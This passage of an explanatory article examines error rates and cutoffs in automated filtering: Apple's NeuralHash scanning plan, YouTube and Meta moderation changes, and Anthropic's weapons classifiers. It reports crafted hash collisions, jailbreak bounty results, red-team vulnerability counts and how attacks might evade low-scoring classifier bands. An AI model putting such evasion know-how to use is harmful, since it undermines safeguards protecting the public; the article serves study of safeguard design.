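| 1 million | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ | 15 |
| 5.7 million | 5.7 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 30 |
| 10 million | 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 |

When the library grows tenfold, from 1 million photos to 10 million, the chance of a wrongful flag rises by a factor of more than 10²⁶, to about one in 4 million. The chance rises so much because 30 false matches would be only three times the expected number in the larger library, compared with 30 times in the smaller one, where that practically never happens. Raising the cutoff from 30 to 40 is enough to restore the promise.

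Apple never said what library size it had assumed. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) points out that the size can be calculated from the published figures, but doesn't calculate it. A cutoff of 30 keeps Apple's one-in-a-trillion promise for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos, or 6.2 million if the system acts only on the 31st match, as the encryption scheme implies. Hardly anyone has a library that large, so an ordinary user's calculated chance of being wrongly flagged was far lower than Apple promised.

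The formula also covers more than the single year in the promise, because matches would accumulate over the life of an account. It gives the chance that an innocent library of a given size has ever crossed the cutoff, which is at least as high as the chance of crossing it in any one year.

Nobody could have worked this out from the promise alone. Open Privacy published its article before Apple released its figures, so it had to guess a cutoff of 10 and a library of 1,278 photos a year. Working backwards from one in a trillion, it calculated a false match rate of 1 in 2,858, about 350 times the rate Apple turned out to have assumed. At the rate Open Privacy calculated, a parent taking 50 photos a day would have had a 6% chance of being wrongly flagged each year.

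### Testing the inputs

The false match rate is harder to check than the arithmetic. Lewis, in *Revisiting First Impressions*, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what kinds of photo were in the test or how many fingerprints were on the list. Both affect the rate. If the list doubled, an innocent photo would have roughly twice as many chances to match something on it.

The type of photo probably matters most for legal pornography, which may look more like the images on the list than holiday pictures do. Apple ran a separate test on about 500,000 such photos and found no false matches. Finding none in a sample that size is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in a million, six times what Apple assumed. But even at that rate, a library would need nearly a million such photos before the calculated chance passed one in a trillion. The two margins together could therefore compensate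 for quite a large error in the rate.

The promised limit depends on false matches being independent. The formula treats each photo as a separate draw, but NeuralHash was designed to give near-identical photos the same fingerprint. If someone takes a burst of 30 shots of one scene, they may all have the same fingerprint. If that fingerprint happens to be on the list, the account gets 30 matches from a single coincidence. At Apple's assumed rate, the chance of that coincidence is one in a million, a million times the promised limit. At the measured rate, it is still 30,000 times the limit.

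Apple's cryptographers knew of this problem. Bhowmick and colleagues note that two copies of an image, saved separately, would count twice towards the cutoff. They write that a mechanism "outside of the cryptographic protocol" handles this, but they don't describe it. If it counted each fingerprint only once, the burst would produce one match and the calculation would largely hold. The one-in-a-trillion figure depended on a component that outsiders could not examine.

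#### Images made to match

A probability calculated from accidental matches doesn't account for people who cause false matches on purpose. Researchers recovered a pre-release version of NeuralHash in August 2021. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on personal devices, reports that they soon published tools for constructing images with a chosen fingerprint. Someone who knew a fingerprint on the list could give harmless pictures that fingerprint and try to get 30 of them into a victim's library.

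Collisions also turned up without tampering in ImageNet, a large collection of photos used in research, according to a report cited in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022). These are weaker evidence against Apple's figure than they may seem, because a collection of a million photos contains about half a trillion pairs that could collide, whereas Apple had measured matches against one particular list.

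Apple's threat model already addressed deliberate collisions. Once an account crossed the cutoff, Apple's servers would run a second, independent perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies. This hash should reject images altered to fool the first. Human reviewers would then check the remaining images and, if they were harmless, leave the account alone and refer the case to engineers. Educated Guesswork called Apple's derivation "fairly reasonable" for accidental errors but useless against an attacker. It added that the second hash would have to stay secret, since an attacker who knew both hashes could try to match both. Apple could keep the second hash secret because it ran only on servers, where Apple could also replace it.

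These checks protect people from a false report better than the formula does. They do less for privacy, because by the time a reviewer rejects a false alarm, a stranger has already looked at someone's photos. Apple's promise was about how often accounts would be wrongly flagged, and it had no number for how often deliberate attacks would cause that.

### The error without a limit

Apple's procedure is a version of the Neyman-Pearson rule in which the cap applies to wrongful flags. Apple set no limit on how many people with abuse images the system could miss.

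Forsyth (2021), a computer vision professor to whom Apple had shown its experimental results, came closest to describing the misses. *Apple's CSAM detection technology* calls the rate at which the system fails to recognise a listed image "moderate", without giving a figure, but judges the system "nearly certain" to identify any attempt to store many such images. Both can be true, because an account with many listed images can reach the threshold of 30 matches even if the system misses some of them. Suppose NeuralHash recognises 80% of listed images, an invented figure, and that misses are independent. An account with 50 listed images would then reach 30 matches more than 99.9% of the time, and one with 40 about 84% of the time. An account with exactly 30 would have a chance of about 0.1%, and one with 29 could not reach the threshold at any recognition rate.

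Apple's two margins made this worse. Unlike the safety margin of a weapons classifier, they protected more innocent accounts but missed more guilty ones. At the measured false match rate, a cutoff of nine would have met the one-in-a-trillion limit even for a library of 5.7 million photos. Accounts with between 9 and 29 recognised abuse images would have gone unflagged because Apple assumed a worse rate than it had found. Apple said it might change the cutoff after measuring the rate in use, as long as the limit was still met.

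The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) called the plan "a win for survivors" whose images people had shared for years, but noted that matching against a list can't stop new images that nobody has listed yet.

### How the plan ended

Apple had promised outsiders more access than most companies offer. It would publish the cutoff for each version of its operating system, let users see it on their own devices, and let auditors confirm on Apple's premises that the list contained only what the child safety organisations had submitted. Lewis replied that these guarantees were only as good as researchers' access to Apple's proprietary code. She also wrote that a verifiable test of the false match rate would have settled many of her technical objections but none of her moral ones.

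The moral and political objections mattered more. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported fears that governments would use the system for mass surveillance. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) summarises the concern that a government could press Apple or NCMEC to add fingerprints of other material to the list. A lower error rate would not prevent this, because the system would be correctly matching the added fingerprints.

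Apple postponed the feature in 2021, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers, and dropped it in December 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). The system never ran on the public's photos, so nobody knows what errors it would have made in use. Apple later told a court that it had abandoned NeuralHash to avoid risks to users' safety and privacy, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026).

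In that case, two people whose childhood abuse images had circulated on iCloud sued Apple in 2024 for failing to use available technology to find such material. The judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 and said that protecting children was a job for lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). According to 凤凰网, the judge found that federal law does not require Apple to look for these images. Douglas's *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (2026) reports that a similar suit by West Virginia will stay in that state's courts.

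### What a chat service would need to do the same

Apple could calculate its cutoff because it had a fixed list of target images, and a person could tell whether a photo was a copy of one by looking at it. No such list exists for harmful requests to a language model, and the same question about a virus may be acceptable from one person and dangerous from another. Apple's method needs a list even for images, and OpenAI's image classifier can't rely on one because it looks for unknown abuse images.

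An AI company could measure how often its classifier wrongly blocks requests by running it on millions of ordinary ones, much as Apple tested its system on 100 million photos. But the companies' public commitments on weapons concern harmful answers, which correspond to the type of error Apple set no limit on. The share of harmful answers that get through is much harder to measure, because real attackers' requests may differ from a company's test prompts.

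Apple could also count matches across an account. Requiring 30 of them reduced a modest error rate per photo to a minute one per account, and Apple could wait for the thirtieth because the system was meant to find existing collections of images. A chat service can likewise count flags before it bans an account, although a microbiologist's wrongful flags would cluster, much as false matches would in a burst of similar photos. But it can't wait for 30 flags before refusing a request, because a single answer may be all an attacker needs.

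## YouTube and Meta, and what happened when moderation cutoffs moved

Apple's system never ran, so its error rates remained predictions. YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have filtered posts automatically for years, and three times they abruptly made their filters stricter or looser. In 2020, when the pandemic sent its reviewers home, YouTube let software remove more videos without a human check. In October 2023, Meta made its filters stricter in parts of the Middle East by lowering their cutoffs, and in January 2025 it announced that it would require higher confidence before its filters removed anything. None of these changes was a controlled test, because what people posted and watched was changing too.

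### Counting what a filter missed

The number of posts a platform removes is a poor guide to how well its filter works. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a rise in hate speech removals could come from more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. Platforms also report the share of removed posts they found before any user complained. Facebook (2021) put its share for hate speech at over 97%, but conceded that this figure leaves out hate speech it didn't find. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) notes that user reports are also incomplete, partly because people don't report content they were looking for.

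Prevalence is the share of all views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Facebook (2019) estimates it by having people label the content in a random sample of views, so a post's chance of being sampled is proportional to its view count. The sample includes posts that no one flagged, posts that a reviewer wrongly cleared and posts that the company removed too late. YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, excludes spam.

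Both figures depend on the amount of rule-breaking content as well as the filter's miss rate. Prevalence is roughly b × (1 − R), where b is the share of views that would go to rule-breaking content without a filter and R is the filter's recall measured in views. With b at 1% and recall at 80%, prevalence is 0.2%. If a war doubles b, prevalence doubles to 0.4% even if recall stays at 80%.

Because rule-breaking views are rare, a simple random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless videos. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube gets a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. A classifier scores the videos, and YouTube sorts views into four bands by score, with a fifth for unscored videos. It samples the riskier bands more heavily, then weights each band's result by its share of all views. In Barnett's illustration, with 4,000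 sampled views a day and a true rate of 0.2%, the daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to match that. Over a quarter, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.01 percentage points.

Google paid for Barnett's review, which found the method "statistically sound". Barnett had no access to the underlying data and did not assess the quality of the human labels.

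### YouTube without its reviewers

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software typically sent suspicious videos to human reviewers, who cleared millions of them each quarter. With far fewer reviewers available, YouTube could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check or let the software remove more on its own, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It chose the second, and for violent extremism and child safety it "accepted a lower level of accuracy". Flags that had previously sent videos to a reviewer now often led straight to removal, which made enforcement stricter even where the cutoff stayed the same.

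The removal and appeal figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the violative view rates from Google's *Transparency Report*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
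| Violative view rate | 0.17–0.20% | 0.18–0.21% |

The jump did not continue an earlier trend. In the last quarter of 2019, YouTube had removed 5.9 million videos and granted about 22% of appeals, according to Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). Google later revised the appeals data for that quarter.

YouTube received 159,000 more appeals in the second quarter than in the first and reinstated 120,000 more videos. If people appealed YouTube's usual removals, and won, at the same rates as in the first quarter, about three quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. The videos that YouTube removed only because it had become stricter were therefore much more likely to be harmless than the ones it would have removed anyway.

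The 161,000 reinstated videos, 1.4% of removals, are a minimum for the number removed wrongly. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.6 million. That is probably far too high, since people who upload spam have little reason to appeal, though some people with a good case may not have appealed either. YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, its penalties against a channel, for removals that no person had reviewed, and 42% of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The Financial Times, quoted by Nieman Lab (2020), wrote that the removals included "a significant proportion that broke no rules".

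YouTube nearly doubled its removals without a measurable fall in the share of views going to rule-breaking videos. The central estimate went from 0.19% to 0.20%, a change smaller than the margin of error. The extra removals may still have helped, because exposure might have risen if YouTube had removed only what its remaining staff could check. The measure also excludes spam, which accounted for 3.2 million of the removals.

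Facebook took the cautious option that YouTube had rejected. Tubefilter reports that Facebook's removals of suicide-related content fell by 79% and its removals of child sexual abuse content fell by almost half. These figures don't measure how much more harmful content people saw.

In September 2020, Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. He said that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", and that YouTube had chosen to err on the side of protecting users, according to Tubefilter (2020). The violative view rate, the share of views that went to videos breaking YouTube's rules, was 0.15–0.17% for July to September, lower than in the quarter of record removals. Most of the July to September quarter came before the announcement, so the returning reviewers can't explain much of the drop.

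### Meta's lower cutoffs in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta's managers made the automatic filters stricter, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner et al., 2023). The comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again, but only there.

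Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* summarises the Journal's reporting on Meta's cutoffs. Meta first lowered the cutoff for offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%. This brought good results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but Meta then lowered the cutoff for Palestinians to 25%.

If those scores were true probabilities, the cost rule implies that at 80% Meta was treating a wrongly suppressed comment as four times as bad as a missed one, and that at 25% it was treating a miss as three times as bad as a wrongful suppression. The relative weight of a miss had risen twelvefold within two weeks. On the same assumption, between 60% and 75% of the comments that scored from 25% to 40%, which Meta suppressed only in the Palestinian territories, would have been within the rules. The real share may have been quite different, because Meta's tools parsed Palestinian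 Arabic poorly and their scores may have been unreliable.

Meta's spokesperson told the Journal that comments from Palestinians broke the rules more often, so the company needed a lower cutoff there to match its results elsewhere. In an internal forum, an employee objected that Meta's words and actions "seem completely opposed", since it had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world. Both sides could appeal to equal treatment, since Meta wanted readers in each region to see about the same amount of abuse, while the employee's objection suggests that commenters should face the same standard everywhere. A single cutoff usually can't achieve both when comments break the rules at different rates in different regions.

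The Oversight Board, which Meta launched to review its moderation decisions, found that the company's changes went beyond comments. Meta had also lowered the cutoffs for removing content under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. It intended the change to be temporary, but had not restored the old cutoffs by December 11. According to PBS, the Board accepted that the change reduced the risk from harmful content, but said that it also made Meta more likely to remove "valuable, non-violating content". The Board overturned both removals it examined. Meta replied that it had already restored the posts and would take no further action, because the Board had made no recommendations.

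One of the two posts was a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The user who posted it appealed, and Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal because the classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, according to the decision in CYRILLA, a legal database. After the Board took up the case, Meta said it could not be sure the video showed what the rule prohibited. A count of successful appeals would have missed this error, because the classifiers' confidence had also decided the appeal.

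Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases in which Meta had suppressed content about Palestine. In more than 300 of them, users showed that they could not appeal. The organisation had asked the public to send in examples and does not present them as representative, so they can't provide an error rate. The lower cutoffs can't explain all of the cases, because Meta most often cited its spam policy, which is not among the four that the Oversight Board listed.

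The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh reported that Meta was hiding comments with the Palestinian flag while incitement against Palestinians spread. If a classifier confuses the two, lowering its cutoff hides more flags along with any incitement it catches. *Facebook is changing its comment settings* (Morris, 2023) reported that Meta also restricted who could comment on Facebook posts in the region. Even a clear fall in abusive comments would therefore be hard to attribute to the cutoff.

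### Meta's reversal in 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). For less severe violations, Meta would act only after a user reported a post. His statement did not include numbers for the new cutoffs.

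Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of the millions of items Meta removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake. The company then raised its cutoffs, added layers of review for some removals, and switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the drop at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

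Those figures appear to count mistakes, and that count falls whenever a company removes less. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the number of wrongful removals can change even if precision stays the same. Social Media Today criticized Meta on the same grounds, adding that the company was taking far less action on bullying and finding less of it before users complained.

Precision is a better test of whether the filters improved. Meta estimates it by sampling removed content and having people relabel it, with a third reviewer to settle disagreements. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*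 (2026). Precision improved, but by much less than a 75% fall in mistakes suggests.

A rough calculation can reconcile the two by showing how a large fall in mistakes can come mostly from removing less. Suppose 15 of every 100 removals were wrong before the change and 10 of every 100 afterwards. For mistakes to fall by 75%, from 15 to 3.75, total removals would have to fall from 100 to about 38. Correct removals would then fall from 85 to about 34, so Meta would have made about 11 fewer mistakes and about 51 fewer correct removals. The calculation mixes American counts with global rates, and Meta may still have removed some of those 51 posts after a user reported them.

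The effect on what people saw is harder to isolate. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. This was no higher than the 0.08–0.09% reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Bickert, 2022). Prevalence rose again in the third quarter of 2025, largely because of changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, according to Meta. Its later summaries, through mid-2026, listed no further notable change. The measure includes only cases that a reviewer can judge without a deeper understanding of the context, according to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* page, so it misses much of the bullying that depends on personal context.

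Violent and graphic content increased much more. Each of Meta's reports gave a different reason for the change:

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Rose | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and labelling |
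| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

By mid-2026, prevalence was about three times its level before the change, but the looser filters can't account for all of that. The best evidence that they did some harm is Meta's own explanation for the second quarter of 2025, because the company had a strong incentive to give a different one. The first-quarter rise of about 2.5 views per 10,000 is the closest thing to a measurement of that harm, though Meta attributed only part of it to the new policy. Meta called this increase of nearly 40% small, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused the company of presenting the results as a victory.

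Meta relaxed its rules on hate speech at the same time, which affected the comparison because some posts that would once have counted as misses no longer did. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the plan to rely less on automation, at least in theory, but condemned the new rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in its 2026 reports.

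Later results suggest that better detection can reduce exposure without a matching rise in mistakes. When Meta adjusted its detection of violent content in late 2025, the prevalence of that content fell by about a fifth, while Meta's overall mistake rate held steady apart from a brief bug. In the first half of 2026, Meta used language models to find more nudity on Facebook. The prevalence of nudity there fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and precision stayed around 91%.

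Outsiders cannot verify most of these numbers. An outside assessment included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) found the company's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 fairly stated. It covered Meta's published figures, which do not include its cutoffs, and it came three years before the change.

### Measuring refusals when no post remains

A chat service could copy the platforms' method by sampling its answers and labelling the ones it should have refused. This would work well for common harms, but it is too coarse for rare ones. YouTube's quarterly margin of error is about 1 view in 10,000, which is ten times the base rate of 1 harmful request in 100,000 in the earlier example. The rise in violent content that Meta called small is 25 times that base rate.

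Sampling the riskier bands more heavily would help only if the missed requests had fairly high scores. If an attacker finds wording that the classifier scores as harmless, the request will fall in the lowest band, where YouTube's method samples the smallest share of items. The method can sample a band more heavily once reviewers find violations there, but violations are so rare that they may never find the first one.

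The platforms' method also works well for measuring wrongful refusals. A company that keeps the requests it blocks can label a random sample of them, as Meta does with removed posts, to estimate its precision without waiting for complaints. The labels need to come from a source other than the classifier that blocked the requests, or the company will repeat the Al-Shifa error.

Appeals would be weaker evidence for a chat service than they were for YouTube. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals, even though they had a finished video to recover. A chat user whose question goes unanswered has nothing to recover and can rephrase it or try another service, and a successful appeal days later may be of no use.

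When a chat service misses a harmful request, it can correct even less. A platform that removes a harmful post late still prevents further views, but a chat service's answer has already reached the one person who wanted it. That person is unlikely to report it, so a chat service that waited for complaints, as Meta does for lesser violations, would find few harmful answers. People also expect a reply within seconds, so humans usually can't review every decision first. A chat service therefore routinely has to make most of its refusals through unchecked automated decisions, which YouTube relied on as an emergency measure in 2020.

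## Anthropic's weapons classifiers, from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its AI model, Claude, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They decide whether to block an answer while Claude is still writing it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first Anthropic model with this protection, which initially covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's standard at the time required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The report gives no limit on how many attempts may succeed or how many harmless requests the classifiers may block. Two research papers give more detail about how Anthropic set the cutoffs for blocking.

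### From a written list to a score

The method starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the first system, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers turned such a list into training data. A language model that had not learned to refuse wrote requests covering every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then had many of these examples translated, reworded or put in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. They trained the classifiers on the results and a pool of ordinary harmless text.

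The first system used an input classifier, which read the request, and an output classifier, which read only the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful. If this score passed the cutoff, the system stopped the answer. Answers on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, averaged about 600 tokens in a sample of 1,000 exchanges. A harmless answer of that length is scored about 600 times, and a single score above the cutoff blocks the rest of it.

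Anthropic expresses its policy in a list of permitted and forbidden requests, uses the list to train the classifier, and refuses requests that score above a cutoff. Suppose a student's question about the history of chemical weapons scores 0.3 and the cutoff is 0.5. Anthropic could refuse it by lowering the cutoff to 0.25, but that would also block requests on every other topic that score between 0.25 and 0.5. Or it could move such history questions to the forbidden side of the list and retrain the classifier, after which the question might score 0.9. Changing the list also changes which refusals count as mistakes.

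The list can have a large effect on refusals. With a list covering all four kinds of weapon, Sharma and colleagues' improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. With a different list, limited to chemical weapons, it added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology list for a later model and retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

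The allowed side of the list also affects how many attacks the classifier catches. For chemical weapons, it includes the chemistry of cooking, high-school laboratory work, and even phishing scams, which this classifier isn't meant to stop. Adding training examples from the allowed side improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. These examples help because the researchers set the cutoff to keep wrongful refusals within a limit. A classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with dangerous chemistry needs a higher cutoff to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

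### The first results, and what 5,000 conversations could show

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with cutoffs that favoured robustness. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

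The team then built the chemical-weapons version, with a longer allowed list, more training data and new cutoffs. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own training. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic described the rise as not statistically significant. The size of rise the sample could have detected depends on how often Claude refused without the classifiers. If that rate was 1%, a comparison of two separate samples of 5,000 would need a rise of about 0.4 points to reach significance. The true rise would have to be about 0.6 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. At a starting rate of 3%, these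 figures become 0.7 points and 1 point.

A rise too small for this test to detect can still affect many people. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean 38,000 more refusals daily. The classifiers can only add refusals to the model's own. If Anthropic scored the same 5,000 conversations with and without the classifiers, and the model's own refusals did not vary, the 19 extra refusals were a real rise. Based on this sample, its true size would be between about 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

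Smaller tests provide even less information about rare errors. Anthropic reported no false positives for a separate nuclear-weapons classifier on several hundred synthetic prompts. Even if 300 of those prompts had been harmless, the result would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1%.

The classifiers also made more errors on chemistry questions than the average rate suggests. In a sample of real users' chemistry questions, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On the chemistry section of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the false positive rate was 26%. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

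In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of its classifiers designed for chemical weapons. For five days, no one got answers to all eight test questions. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a real attacker's because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have responded to successful attacks.

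### Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the design in three steps. They first replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. "Heat it for ten minutes" could come from a soup recipe or a weapons recipe, and the request shows which. With the exchange classifier, the safeguards needed 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

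To save compute, the team added a first classifier that screened every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a second. The first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but because it read all of them, it accounted for 77% of the total.

The final system replaced that lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which uses the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because Claude has already computed these numbers, the probe adds very little computation. In the paper's example, based on an open model from Google, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

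A probe that reacted to single tokens would stop many harmless answers. The researchers therefore averaged its score over 16 tokens during training, and used a similar running average in operation. When the average passes a cutoff, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores, expressed as log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

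If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one. Combining the scores caught more attacks than using either alone, partly because the two tended to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (previous design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
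|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that their system uses about one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, the most computationally demanding design they tried, and about 1/29 of that of the previous design. Of the 40-fold saving, a more efficient version of the exchange classifier accounts for a factor of three, screening with a lighter classifier for a factor of almost two, and the probe for a factor of eight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

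The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in which the system scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate includes every query the system would have refused, but if harmful queries are rare, nearly all of those would have been harmless.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Most of that drop came before any of the new features were added, since the rebuilt version of the previous design refused only 0.073%. The rebuilt version had a different list and a different cutoff, and the published figures do not separate their effects. The final system refused about a third less than the rebuilt version.

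Red-teamers also tested the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found one such attack, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

One vulnerability is too few to rank this system reliably above the others. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the previous design had 13 in 695,000. This is better evidence that judging whole exchanges helps. The system with two separate classifiers also withstood the bounty programme, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial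 effort and automated tools.

### Why the probe can be loose and the final check strict

In the earlier example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose the probe flags 99% of harmful requests and 5.5% of harmless ones at a loose cutoff, and 80% and 0.1% at a strict cutoff. Suppose the final check refuses 96% of the harmful requests that reach it and 0.9% of the harmless ones. The 5.5% and the resulting refusal rate of about 0.05% at the loose cutoff match the real system, and the other figures are invented.

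| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Requests sent to the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose probe that refuses by itself | 99 | 550,000 | none |
| Strict probe that refuses by itself | 80 | 10,000 | none |
| Loose probe, then final check | 95 | about 5,000 | about 550,000 |

When a flag only sends a request to the final check, a false alarm uses a little computing and the user may never notice it. If each flag meant a refusal, a loose probe would be intolerable. A harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the final check, so a strict probe would let 20 harmful requests through however good the final check was.

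The final check needs a high cutoff, so that it refuses only on strong evidence, because its mistakes reach users. In the real system, it refused only about 1 in 110 of the exchanges it received. It could use a lot of compute on each exchange because it read only 5.5% of the traffic.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tests a different arrangement, in which a small guard model decides the clear cases and passes those it is unsure about to a larger model. One such pair cost 55% less than the larger model alone and stayed within one percentage point of its accuracy. The small model can refuse a request by itself when it is confident, whereas Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one.

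A monitor that never refuses anything can also have a loose cutoff. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. If each flag led to a refusal, that rate would cause about 100,000 wrongful refusals a day in the example.

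### Which limit determined the cutoff

Both papers fixed the rate of refusals and then measured how many attacks got through. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of input and output cutoffs and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate for longer conversations, and the rate for single questions could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points.

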